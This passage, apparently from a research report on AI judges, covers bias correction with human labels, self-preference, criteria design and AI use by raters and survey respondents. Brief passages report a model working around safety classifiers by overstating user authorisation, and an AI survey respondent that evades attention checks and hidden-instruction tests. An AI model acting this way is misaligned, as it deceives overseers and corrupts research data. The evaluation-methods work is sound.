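The benchmark is better suited to comparing versions of a judge, since all of them are scored against the same labels. Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions did not increase exact matches. Having the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, raised exact matches from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories over the previous version and three over the original. Because a model supplied most of the labels, this gain may not mean closer agreement with the engineers.

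### How laboratories grade behaviour tests

Anthropic's broadest alignment test uses models both to hold the conversations and to grade them. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the test as Anthropic ran it on Claude Mythos Preview, describes about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions. In each session, an investigator model plays the user, invents tool results and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scores the tested model on about 30 aspects of behaviour, including honesty and safety.

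In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in this audit, and better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Small differences like the one with Opus 5 are the hardest to interpret, because a judge slightly more lenient towards one model's style could produce them. People would have to grade transcripts from both models to rule that out.

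The card also describes particular actions, which are easier to verify. Internal monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, which people can check against what the user wrote. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists reports from pilot use and testing by the outside company Andon Labs alongside the audit. These other sources need not share the faults of the audit's judge.

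OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) specifies which of its alignment tests the company built after training, and cautions that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. Using new tests ensures that the model has not already learned the questions, but the grading is still not independent if the judge, or a closely related model, also scored the model's answers during training.

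## Correcting model labels with a sample of human labels

A laboratory can still use a biased judge if it corrects the judge's scores with human labels. People label a random sample of the answers, and the laboratory subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's average score for all the answers. The result is an estimate of the average score people would give, even if the judge is from the same model family as the assistant or helped train it.

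### The prediction-powered estimator

Suppose a model judge rates 80% of an assistant's 10,000 answers acceptable. The laboratory draws another 200 answers at random from the same source, and both the judge and people rate them. The judge accepts 81% of these and people accept 72%. The judge's acceptance rate is about 9 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 71%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues named this method prediction-powered inference in 2023. If m is the judge's verdict and h the human one, each 1 for "acceptable" and 0 otherwise, the estimator is

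estimate = average of m over the N answers that only the judge rated + average of (h − m) over the n answers that people rated too

Over many random samples, the first average comes out at the judge's acceptance rate and the second at the human rate minus the judge's, so adding the two cancels the judge's rate and leaves the human rate. This holds even if the judge is inaccurate or its errors depend on the assistant's. The laboratory whose assistant agreed with the stand-in on 90% of yes/no questions needed s − 2j to work out how often the assistant matched people. The second average estimates s − 2j directly, including the effect of shared errors.

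A poor judge costs precision instead. The variance of the estimate is

Var(m)/N + Var(h − m)/n

If the judge wrongly accepts 12% of the 200 answers and wrongly rejects 3%, the standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.16/10,000 + 0.142/200), or about 0.027. The 200 human labels alone would give 0.032. Reaching 0.027 with only human labels would take about 280 of them, so adding the 10,000 model labels reduces the error about as much as adding 80 human labels. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the sample of 200, and another million model labels would hardly reduce it. The judge's uncorrected estimate of 80% has a standard error of only 0.004, but it is nine points too high.

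With a bad enough judge, the corrected estimate would be noisier than an estimate from the human labels alone. Statisticians avoid this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates. The weight on the corrected estimate depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track people's, and it would be zero for a useless judge. In the example, the best weight is 0.68, which lowers the standard error to 0.025 and raises the value of the model labels to that of about 113 human labels.

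The correction treats the human labels as correct, so mistakes in them carry over to the result, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge that usually agrees with people can still need correction. If it agrees with them on a share r of answers, its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together make up 1 − r of the answers. Its bias is the difference between the two, so it can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. The judge in the example agrees with people on 85% of answers, so it could have been off by 15 points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, add that the bias can differ from one tested model to the next. This judge could therefore be trusted to rank two assistants only if their true scores differed by more than 30 points. To be trusted with a two-point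 difference, a judge would have to agree with people on more than 99% of answers.

A judge can even reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, while two newer models get all of those right and some of the others, for totals of 85% and 95%. If the laboratory uses the judge's answers as the key, a model's correct answers are marked wrong wherever the judge is mistaken. The weaker model then scores 95%, because it shares the judge's mistakes on 15% of the questions, and the stronger one scores 85%, because it shares them on only 5%.

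Dorner and colleagues illustrated this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They used GPT-4's answers as the key and created fictitious models by replacing some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers with right ones. In a more realistic test, Llama-3 70B, which answered 79% of the questions correctly, supplied the key for ten leading models. The resulting ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

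Correction removes the bias, but how much human labour does the judge then save? Dorner and colleagues proved that, for yes/no verdicts, no unbiased method can do better than the weighted estimator, and that it multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example ρ² is about 0.37, so even with unlimited model labels the 200 human labels could do the work of only 316.

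Their main result applies to a judge that misjudges at least as many answers as the tested model gets wrong. At least half of the answers such a judge rejects are good. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are bad and the judge also makes 50 mistakes. At best, it rejects all 50 bad answers and 50 good ones, so a rejected answer is no more likely to be bad than good. Under these conditions, ρ² cannot exceed one half, and the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

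This is the usual situation when a laboratory uses an older model to test its newest one. The limit applies however often the judge agrees with people. If people reject 5% of answers and the judge rejects 5% at random, the two agree on about 90% of answers and the judge has no overall bias, but its labels do not reduce the number of human labels needed.

The experimental results were below the limit. On MMLU, the multiplier stayed under two, often well under, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot answers in pairs, the multiplier with GPT-4 as the judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped a little. All these models are old, but the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the tested model, so replacing both with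 newer ones does not remove it.

The limit does not apply where judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could in principle make a sample of human labels as useful as one up to four times its size. Judging may be easier when the task is to check whether an assistant contradicted a document it was given, but it probably isn't when the task is to decide whether the assistant's advice was tactful.

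### Prediction and measurement

Whether researchers need human labels depends on what they use a model for. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, distinguish prediction from measurement. In prediction, researchers use a text to forecast something they can later observe, such as whether a bill will pass. They can score the forecasts against real outcomes, and the only condition is that the model's training data do not overlap with the test cases. In measurement, the model labels something that people would otherwise have to judge, such as a bill's topic. Researchers cannot check these labels against a later outcome, so they need a validation sample of human labels. Ludwig and colleagues treat the use of simulated participants to supplement real ones as measurement, though Hullman and colleagues warn that the gain in precision may be modest because human behaviour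 varies so much.

The correction also works for a difference between groups. Model labels distort that difference when the model's errors differ between the groups, as in the earlier example of simulated donations. If a laboratory wants to know whether its assistant flatters self-described experts more than other users, it can use the validation sample to estimate the judge's average error in each group. It then subtracts the difference between those errors from the difference it found in the full data.

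Ludwig and colleagues tried the method on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained annotators had already sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and estimated how a bill's topic related to facts about its sponsor, such as party. Estimates that used labels from four GPT models directly were substantially biased in most cases. The corrected estimates were reliably close to the truth, and their 95% confidence intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected estimates were also always more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

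Without correction, changing the model or the wording of the prompt could change the size or even the sign of an estimated relationship, so a researcher could try prompts until one gave the desired answer. After correction with the sample of human labels, every prompt produces an estimate of the same quantity, the one that the human labels define.

### When the sample comes from another population

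All of this assumes that the sample comes from the answers under study. Laboratories will be tempted to reuse an old one, because people would otherwise have to label new answers for every new model. Suppose the judge from the example accepts 90% of a new assistant's answers, and the laboratory corrects this figure with the 200 labels it already has. The result depends on what it assumes has stayed the same:

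| What stays the same | Value in the old sample | Estimate for the new assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's overall bias | 9 points too generous | 81% |
| What a verdict means | People accept 85% of what the judge accepts and 16% of what it rejects | 78% |
| The judge's error rates | The judge accepts 96% of good answers and 43% of bad ones | 89% |

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, show that the last two assumptions contradict each other unless the judge is perfect or the share of good answers is the same in both populations. If the share were known to be the same, the laboratory would not need a new estimate. They advise researchers to choose between the assumptions based on the causal relationship between the outcome and the data used to predict it. A burned field looks different from space wherever it is, so a satellite's error rates may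 carry over to a new region. Phone records only help predict poverty, so it is more plausible in that case that a given prediction implies the same chance of poverty in a new population. A model judge fits neither case well, because the model and the human both react to the same answer, and a new assistant's style may affect their verdicts differently.

The assumption of constant error rates is common in work on model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's score with a formula from epidemiology:

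corrected score = (judge's acceptance rate − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and a₀ is the share of bad answers that it accepts. The 89% in the table comes from this calculation. The denominator measures the judge's quality, and when it is small, small errors in a₀ or a₁ cause large errors in the result.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when two models share one set of calibration labels. On biology questions with a known answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Applying the formula with shared labels made the comparison worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, as shown by the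 formula's denominator, which was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

The prediction-powered estimator, with separate labels for each model, got the direction right but put Gemma ahead by about 15 points. An unbiased method is right on average over many samples but can still be off on a single one. On maths questions, the judge seemed about equally good with both models and the true gap was only 0.3 points, but the shared labels again produced a confident but false difference. Fiedler therefore recommends collecting labels for every model in a comparison and reporting the judge's quality on each.

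### Rare failures and limits on the judge's errors

Safety tests are often used to decide whether an assistant meets a limit, such as failing in fewer than 5% of conversations. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert such a limit into a threshold for the share of conversations the judge flags. If the judge flags 90% of real failures and 10% of good conversations, it will flag 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of conversations with an assistant that fails exactly 5% of the time. The researchers then set the threshold below 14% to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, so that an unsafe assistant rarely passes.

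The allowance can be large. Suppose the two rates are estimated from 100 human-labelled conversations, five of them failures, and the judge then rates 10,000 more. Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the threshold from 14% to about 9%. But the judge flags about 10% of good conversations, so even a flawless assistant would probably not pass. With 100 human labels and no judge, an assistant with at most one failure would pass a standard test at the same 5% risk of error. In this example, adding the judge makes the test less likely to pass a safe assistant. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which their test beats human labels alone. They also find that a test with exactly known error rates would do much better than any practical method, which has to estimate them.

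Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to recover some of it by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. They compute the range from the human labels, then choose the failure rate, and the error rates within that range, that best fit all the data. The restriction makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but biases it if the range is wrong. In a test on unsafe answers from the model Alpaca-7B, this method reduced the mean squared error by around 9% compared with the best standard methods. When human labels were scarce, estimating the error rates separately for answers the judge was more and less confident about reduced it by over 30%.

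The trade becomes worse as human labels accumulate. According to their analysis of fixed limits, the bias from a wrong limit persists while the advantage in precision shrinks, so the unrestricted methods do better once there are enough labels. When failures are rare, as serious ones usually are in alignment tests, a wrong limit on false alarms does the most damage.

### Correcting a judge without human labels

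Could researchers avoid human labels by modelling the judge's known biases? Many judges favour elaborate answers, and a common remedy is to fit a statistical model of pairwise verdicts with a term for elaboration:

log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (elaboration of A − elaboration of B) + position effect

The coefficient c is meant to measure the bias so that researchers can remove it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the verdicts contain no information about c. If every elaborate answer were one unit better and c were one unit smaller, the judge would give each verdict with the same probability. More comparisons therefore cannot show whether the elaborate answers are better or the judge overrates them, and in data from real judges, 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

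Software still returns a value for c because it starts from an assumption about which values are likely, which in effect treats elaboration and quality as unrelated. The correction helped Xu and colleagues find the best answers where that was roughly true, but it removed real quality differences from the scores where better answers also tended to be longer. GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, while frontier judges needed no such correction.

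They propose two solutions. Researchers can obtain trusted labels for a few items, ten or more in their tests, and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. Or they can show the judge the same content in a short and an elaborate version, so that any preference must come from the presentation. The second method needs no human labels, but it assumes that people would find both versions equally good. For an assistant's explanations, that assumption may itself need to be checked with people.

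Position bias can be identified from the verdicts, provided that researchers swap the order of the answers, as *BayesJudge* (2026) confirmed in simulations.

Another method uses several judges and estimates each one's accuracy from the pattern of their agreement alone. It requires at least three judges that are better than chance and whose errors are independent. Dell and Rambachan tested this independence assumption on models that labelled bills and speeches from Congress. When one model was given different prompts, its errors departed from independence by 3 to 20 times the threshold for statistical significance. Errors were also correlated across models. They conclude that the assumption is not credible for language models, which leaves the validation sample as the cleanest solution.

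### Whether a model can replace an annotator

Researchers use the alternative annotator test to decide whether a model is good enough to replace a person, whereas correction improves the estimate from whatever judge is available. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the test to justify GPT-4o mini as a judge of feature descriptions.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, have at least three people label 50 to 100 items. They set one person aside and compare that person's labels with the others', then do the same with the model's labels. Let p_model be the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and p_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if a statistical test supports

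p_model > p_person − ε

The allowance ε accounts for the model's lower cost and ranges from 0.1 for crowdworkers to 0.2 for experts. The researchers repeat the test for each person, adjust for the number of tests, and accept the model if it beats at least half of the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one way of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

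The test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the labels' agreement changes. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best of several prompts for each model. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because a prompt chosen after seeing the results may have done best partly by chance.

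A judge that passes either test can still give biased scores. Both tests compare the model with a typical annotator, and a model can do well by giving the most popular answer. It can also be as accurate as a person overall while its mistakes favour one assistant, as happened with Dubois and colleagues' simulated annotators. A laboratory should therefore still correct the scores of a judge that passes. It can use the labels from the test for this if people labelled a random sample of the tested assistant's own answers.

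## Test designs that keep the reference independent of the model

A sample of human labels can correct a biased judge's results after the test. Researchers can also design the test so that fewer factors unrelated to human judgment can make the tested model and the reference agree. In the laboratory's test, the stand-in set the standard for a preferable answer and applied it to all 1,000 questions, and it may also have shaped the assistant's training. The designs differ in which of these roles they remove from the stand-in.

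### Judges from another model family

The easiest change is to use a judge from a different developer, so that a judge's bias toward models from its own family doesn't help the tested model. *Who Judges Matters* found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different outcome from a panel balanced across four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of that difference would occur with any change of panel, since dropping one family from a balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

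Model judges can favour their own work even when every criterion has a definite answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to have said it would pass if the program was its own as it was if an unrelated model had written it. Such errors were rare, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. GPT-5's own failures may be harder for it to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of programs of similar difficulty. A majority vote of judges from five model families, including GPT-5, lowered the ratio from 20 to about 4.

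The vote did not remove errors that the five judges shared. On tests that every model's program had failed, the correct verdict was always "fail", yet the judges passed the same failures more often than chance would predict, perhaps because they had shared training text. Of Kohli's nine judges, the last four added only about 0.2 of an independent vote. On two of three datasets, the best single judge was more accurate than the whole panel.

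Some checks have found that the judge's model family has little effect on results. In *User as Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 regraded 7,700 answers that Gemini 3 Flash had already graded, and the ranking of the seven systems stayed the same. On one of the two benchmarks, the judges' chance-corrected agreement was 0.89 to 0.97. But Gemini had also written the answers for all seven systems, so a preference for its own text could have raised every score without changing the ranking. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compares models from several families and reports no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family. Its conclusions changed noticeably only when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the sole judge, and that model also agreed least with human annotators.

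The choice of outside judge also matters. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model audit the verdicts of a Qwen judge that had been given misleading cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. An auditor from the Qwen family repaired only a fraction of the damage, and the best outside auditor depended on the type of cue, so a lab that doesn't know its judge's main bias can't be sure which outside model will catch it.

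### Criteria written by people

Researchers can have people decide what a good answer must contain and ask the model only whether each item is there, rather than which answer is better. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool for doing this. An expert reads anonymised answers in random order and highlights important passages or types notes. For example, if the expert highlights a passage about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry, the model rewrites it as a question about how demand for avocados contributed to crime. The expert can edit the question, and marks the information as essential, desirable or something to avoid. The software then shows which answers would match, so the expert can adjust the wording before the model applies it to all the answers.

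The model does not propose the criteria, so its preferences cannot set the standard. But an expert who draws criteria from existing answers may overlook something that all of them omit. The tool also lets the expert adjust the weights and compare the final ranking with an informal impression of the systems. This can expose a faulty criterion, but if the expert keeps adjusting until the ranking looks right, the ranking is no longer an independent test of that impression. Dietz presents a prototype but no experiment.

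HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies the same division of labour on a large scale. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria written by physicians. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain the scoring. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for errors and risks, and a model decides which criteria an answer meets:

score = points for the criteria met / highest possible positive points

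An answer that earns 12 of 20 possible points and loses 5 for unsafe advice scores 35%.

HealthBench includes a set of physicians' verdicts for checking the model that matches answers to criteria. Pombal and colleagues report that five large models acting as judges scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on this set in balanced F1, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5 at best. Matching is partly a matter of opinion, even for experts. Pairs of physicians who independently checked answers for the Japanese version gave the same verdict on 75.6% of criteria.

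Model judges can also favour their own answers when people have written the criteria. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than expected from the scores of a five-model panel and its own usual strictness. The small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points higher. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were among the most affected. These figures measure how far a judge departs from other models, which may also be wrong.

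Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, report results that can be used to estimate how much human-written criteria help when a model still matches reports to them. They ranked 59 report-writing systems and compared each ranking with one for which people had both written the criteria and done the matching. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.58 when a model matched reports to the human criteria and 0.51 when models did both jobs. Most of the disagreement therefore appeared as soon as a model did the matching, which this design leaves to it. The ranking covers only 16 topics, so part of the gap may be noise.

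A checklist needs a threshold for how many criteria an answer must meet, and people can set that too. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases 30 criteria. To keep the grading model from influencing the threshold, they had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers. The average answer met about 10 criteria, so they set the threshold at 10. Physicians' answers therefore met, on average, only about a third of the criteria that other physicians considered relevant. A checklist measures how much an answer covers, so it may reward a model for a long answer when a doctor would reasonably give a short one.

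### Labels given before any suggestion

A model can also influence the reference when annotators see its label before choosing their own, as in the quotation-labelling study described earlier. Asking them to choose first prevents this.

Hiding the source of a suggestion is a weaker protection. For *JHealthBench-L*, GPT-5.5 drafted Japanese versions of the HealthBench criteria, and specialists who could see the drafts adopted 81% of its proposals. Other physicians then reviewed the criteria without knowing who had written them. They flagged problems in 5.0% of the adopted proposals, 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites and 14.1% of the plain machine translations. This is good evidence that the drafts were competent, but the reviewers read a finished criterion before forming a view, so the result does not show what they would have written unprompted. The same physicians' verdicts on whether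 an answer met each criterion are more independent, since two people judged each answer separately.

Dietz objects that unaided labelling is demanding. Experts who must give a long answer a single score get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go. Narrower questions help, as does showing annotators a model's suggestion after they have recorded their own answer. Researchers can then keep both answers and measure how often the suggestion changed an annotator's mind.

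### Known answers and real outcomes

Researchers can sometimes score a judge without asking for anyone's opinion, because they know the right answer from how they made the item. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand series of measurements. The researchers first choose the correct answer, for example that a series has a stable average, and then generate a series that fits it.

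The same idea works for texts. A researcher could take 100 accurate summaries and change one fact in a copy of each. A good judge should flag the altered copies but not the originals. To test a whole audit, the researcher could train a copy of an assistant to flatter anyone who claims to be an expert, then see whether the auditors discover it. The subliminal-learning experiments planted a known trait in a similar way.

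Tests that use planted errors don't rely on other models' opinions, but they cover only the flaws that somebody thought to plant. Planted errors may be cruder than natural ones, and if a model wrote the altered sentences, a judge might recognize them by that model's style. The method also requires everybody to agree that the change made the text worse, which is easy with a false date but much harder with a tactless remark.

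When an answer has consequences, researchers can use those instead of a judge's verdict. Pombal and colleagues' judges had to guess whether code would pass its tests, but a developer can run the tests, much as τ-bench checks its database. For a writing assistant, the outcome might be whether people keep or undo its suggestions. These choices come from people rather than a judge, but they don't always show what people would endorse. Users may return every day to a flattering assistant that gives them bad advice. Choices also depend on things like price and layout, so the laboratory would have to assign users to assistants at random.

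### Control comparisons and circularity probes

A high score means little if something that clearly should score low can also get one. Heap and colleagues checked for this problem in feature explanations by using random networks as a control. In alignment research, the control would be a model known not to match people. If that model also scores well, the test cannot detect misalignment.

*DoGMaTiQ* shows why controls matter even for a good method. Its software has a model write many possible criteria for each topic and then selects 20 using measures of quality. The researchers also tried selecting 20 at random. They compared the resulting rankings with one based on human-written criteria, and a model did the matching in every case:

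| How the software obtained the criteria | Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote them, selected for quality | 0.899 |
| Claude wrote them, selected at random | 0.737 |
| Llama wrote them, selected for quality | 0.465 |
| Llama wrote them, selected at random | 0.506 |

With Claude's criteria, careful selection produced a correlation of 0.899, compared with 0.737 for random selection. Careful selection helped, but random selection had already recovered much of the ranking.

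The low figures for Llama led Li and colleagues to test for circularity. Ten of the 59 systems used Llama to run Crucible, a method that writes a list of criteria and builds the report around it. These ten stood out with inflated scores when Llama also wrote the evaluation criteria, but not when Claude did. Li and colleagues expect that systems running Crucible on Claude would benefit in the same way from Claude's criteria, though they did not test this. Llama's criteria were also less suited to the users' requests, which may explain part of the low correlation, but a general weakness would not obviously favour those ten systems.

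The probe works because the researchers knew which systems shared a model with the evaluation. The probe compares how much related and unrelated systems gain when the evaluator changes. If Claude and Llama both overrate the same kind of report, changing the evaluator will not reveal it.

Researchers can also choose questions on which people and models are known to differ, such as those where people prefer the shorter of two answers. A model that only matches the stand-in's preferences should do badly on them. The score helps diagnose this problem but doesn't estimate everyday performance. People have to identify the questions, because choosing them with models can defeat the purpose. Gwiazda and colleagues discard question templates that weaker models answer better than stronger ones. This is a sensible way to find broken questions in their setting, but in a preference test it could remove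 exactly the cases where capable models share a mistake.

### Whether a model can validate its own labels

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) argues that researchers can validate labels without any human reference. Human labels are expensive, annotators are subjective and get tired, and crowdworkers may secretly use language models. Hansen therefore checks a label against the text it describes.

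Suppose a model labels a news item "negative", then writes 100 new items from that label and a short description of the topic and style. The label passes if the original is about as similar to the new items as they are to one another, as measured by an embedding model. The test can be used only if the model recovers the right label from texts it wrote itself, and if texts written from different labels are clearly different.

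The method rejected a model's label that wrongly described a passage from a bank's annual filing as discussing "investments", a topic Hansen had chosen because the passage did not discuss it. It also rejected a label for a sarcastic online conversation that people would find hard to classify too. On sentences from financial news, 82% of the labels passed where the human annotators had all agreed, and 68% passed where they had agreed less. The labels matched the human ones for 92% of the first group of sentences and 65% of the second.

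Whenever the model and people disagreed, the people had chosen "neutral". Hansen suggests that the model sometimes detected financial meaning that they had missed. This is possible, and human labels should not automatically be treated as correct. But the task was to judge whether the news would affect the share price, so checking later price movements would have settled the disagreements better than asking the model to confirm its own interpretation.

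A model can be consistent about the wrong concept. For example, a model that confuses politeness with honesty would label a polite evasion "honest", write more polite evasions when asked for honest answers, and then classify those as honest. Its "dishonest" examples would be rude, so the two sets would look different and every check would pass. Hansen acknowledges that the method would miss errors that cancel out in both directions, but considers them unlikely. Yet she also defends the method on the grounds that a model uses the same network to classify texts and to write them, and this makes matching errors more likely.

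The check for clear differences is also weaker than it sounds. Its threshold is set by repeatedly generating texts from the same two labels and measuring their similarity in the same way, so about 95% of these checks would pass even if the labels made no difference to the texts. In one experiment, the model recovered the label "mostly negative" from only 5% to 7% of the texts it had written for that label, yet those texts still passed the check against "negative" ones.

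Checking a model's internal consistency is useful for rejecting labels, since a model that cannot recognise its own examples of "vague" writing should not be used to measure vagueness. The check cannot replace a human reference, because a model with its own stable concept of vagueness would pass about as easily as one that shares ours. It can also be hard to use in alignment tests, because models may refuse to write the deceptive or hateful examples it needs.

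### Repairing the 90% result

If the laboratory that reported 90% agreement tried to repair its test by having people settle only the 100 questions on which the two models disagreed, it would miss every error the models share. Those errors are all among the 900 questions on which the models agreed.

It should instead draw 300 of the 1,000 questions at random and recruit people from the population named in its claim, such as the assistant's future users. Five people answer each question without seeing either model's choice, and the order of the two answers varies. Suppose the sample contains 270 agreements and 30 disagreements, and the majority of the five sides with the assistant as follows:

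| | Questions | People side with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Both models chose the same answer | 270 | 238 |
| The models chose different answers | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 300 | 250 |

The assistant matches people on 83% of questions, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. The two models can agree with each other more often, on 90% of questions, because they are both wrong on 32 of them. To judge whether 83% is good, the laboratory can score each person against the majority of the other four, then score the assistant against the same groups of four.

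The laboratory can run further checks without additional people. It can measure how often a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the stand-in. If the rule reaches 85%, the assistant's 90% is mostly evidence that the assistant and the stand-in both favor longer answers. The laboratory can also replace the stand-in with a model from another family and test several assistants. If its own assistant's agreement rate falls much more than the others', the original stand-in's relation to that assistant probably inflated the first result. To check that the stand-in detects plain mistakes, the staff can add pairs of otherwise equal answers, with a factual error inserted into one answer in each pair.

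*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for reporting on a model judge. The questions cover the judge's version and date of access, its exact prompt, the alternatives researchers tried first, and the harm a wrong result could do. *Who Judges Matters* adds that researchers should show both answer orders, report how often the verdict reverses, and say how results change with the panel. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* warns that a single accuracy or correlation figure is not enough because it can hide a judge's particular biases.

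None of the 45 questions asks directly whether the judge helped train the tested model, so the laboratory should add that information. Its announcement could read: "Our assistant agreed with Model X, which supplied some of the assistant's training preferences, on 90% of 1,000 questions. On 300 of those questions, chosen at random, the assistant agreed with the majority of five future users 83% of the time."

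## When the human labels are themselves unreliable

The laboratory's repaired result, 83% agreement with the majority of five future users, is only as reliable as those users' answers. Even well-qualified people often disagree, as pairs of physicians did on about a quarter of the Japanese HealthBench criteria. Agreement may be low because some raters asked a model for the answer, had no opinion, had to pick between two reasonable answers, or could not tell which answer was right.

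### Raters who ask a model

The problem appeared soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had MTurk workers summarise abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model.

AI use has also spread to the people who rate answers for AI developers. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that companies supplying OpenAI with human raters have fired several of them for using AI. An internal document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of relying on AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Another rater, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. These few anonymous accounts don't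 show how common such behaviour is.

Researchers have better figures for online surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents that complete whole surveys. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept five that these people rarely failed and AI agents often did. Two of the five hide an instruction in transparent text that only software can read. The recruitment platform Prolific funded a third study, which used the company's own detection tool and is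 the subject of Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

| Source | Flagged on MTurk | Flagged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | 84% | 8% on Prolific |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | 41% | 6% on Prolific, up to 20% on Qualtrics |
| Prolific's study, from Retraction Watch | 16% | Under 1% across 12 companies |

The platform clearly matters, but the exact rates are uncertain. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. In Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' study, 2.4% of the people tested in person also failed, so the 6% on Prolific may be mostly false alarms. But their tests may also miss people who only get help from a model. A looser criterion gives a much higher figure. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page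 with an open question.

Researchers also disagree about how serious the threat from AI survey respondents could become. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have ties to Prolific, answer in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is far easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. Cost is another obstacle. In Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' study, only one agent evaded all the tests it faced, and it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Its designer also knew the tests in advance.

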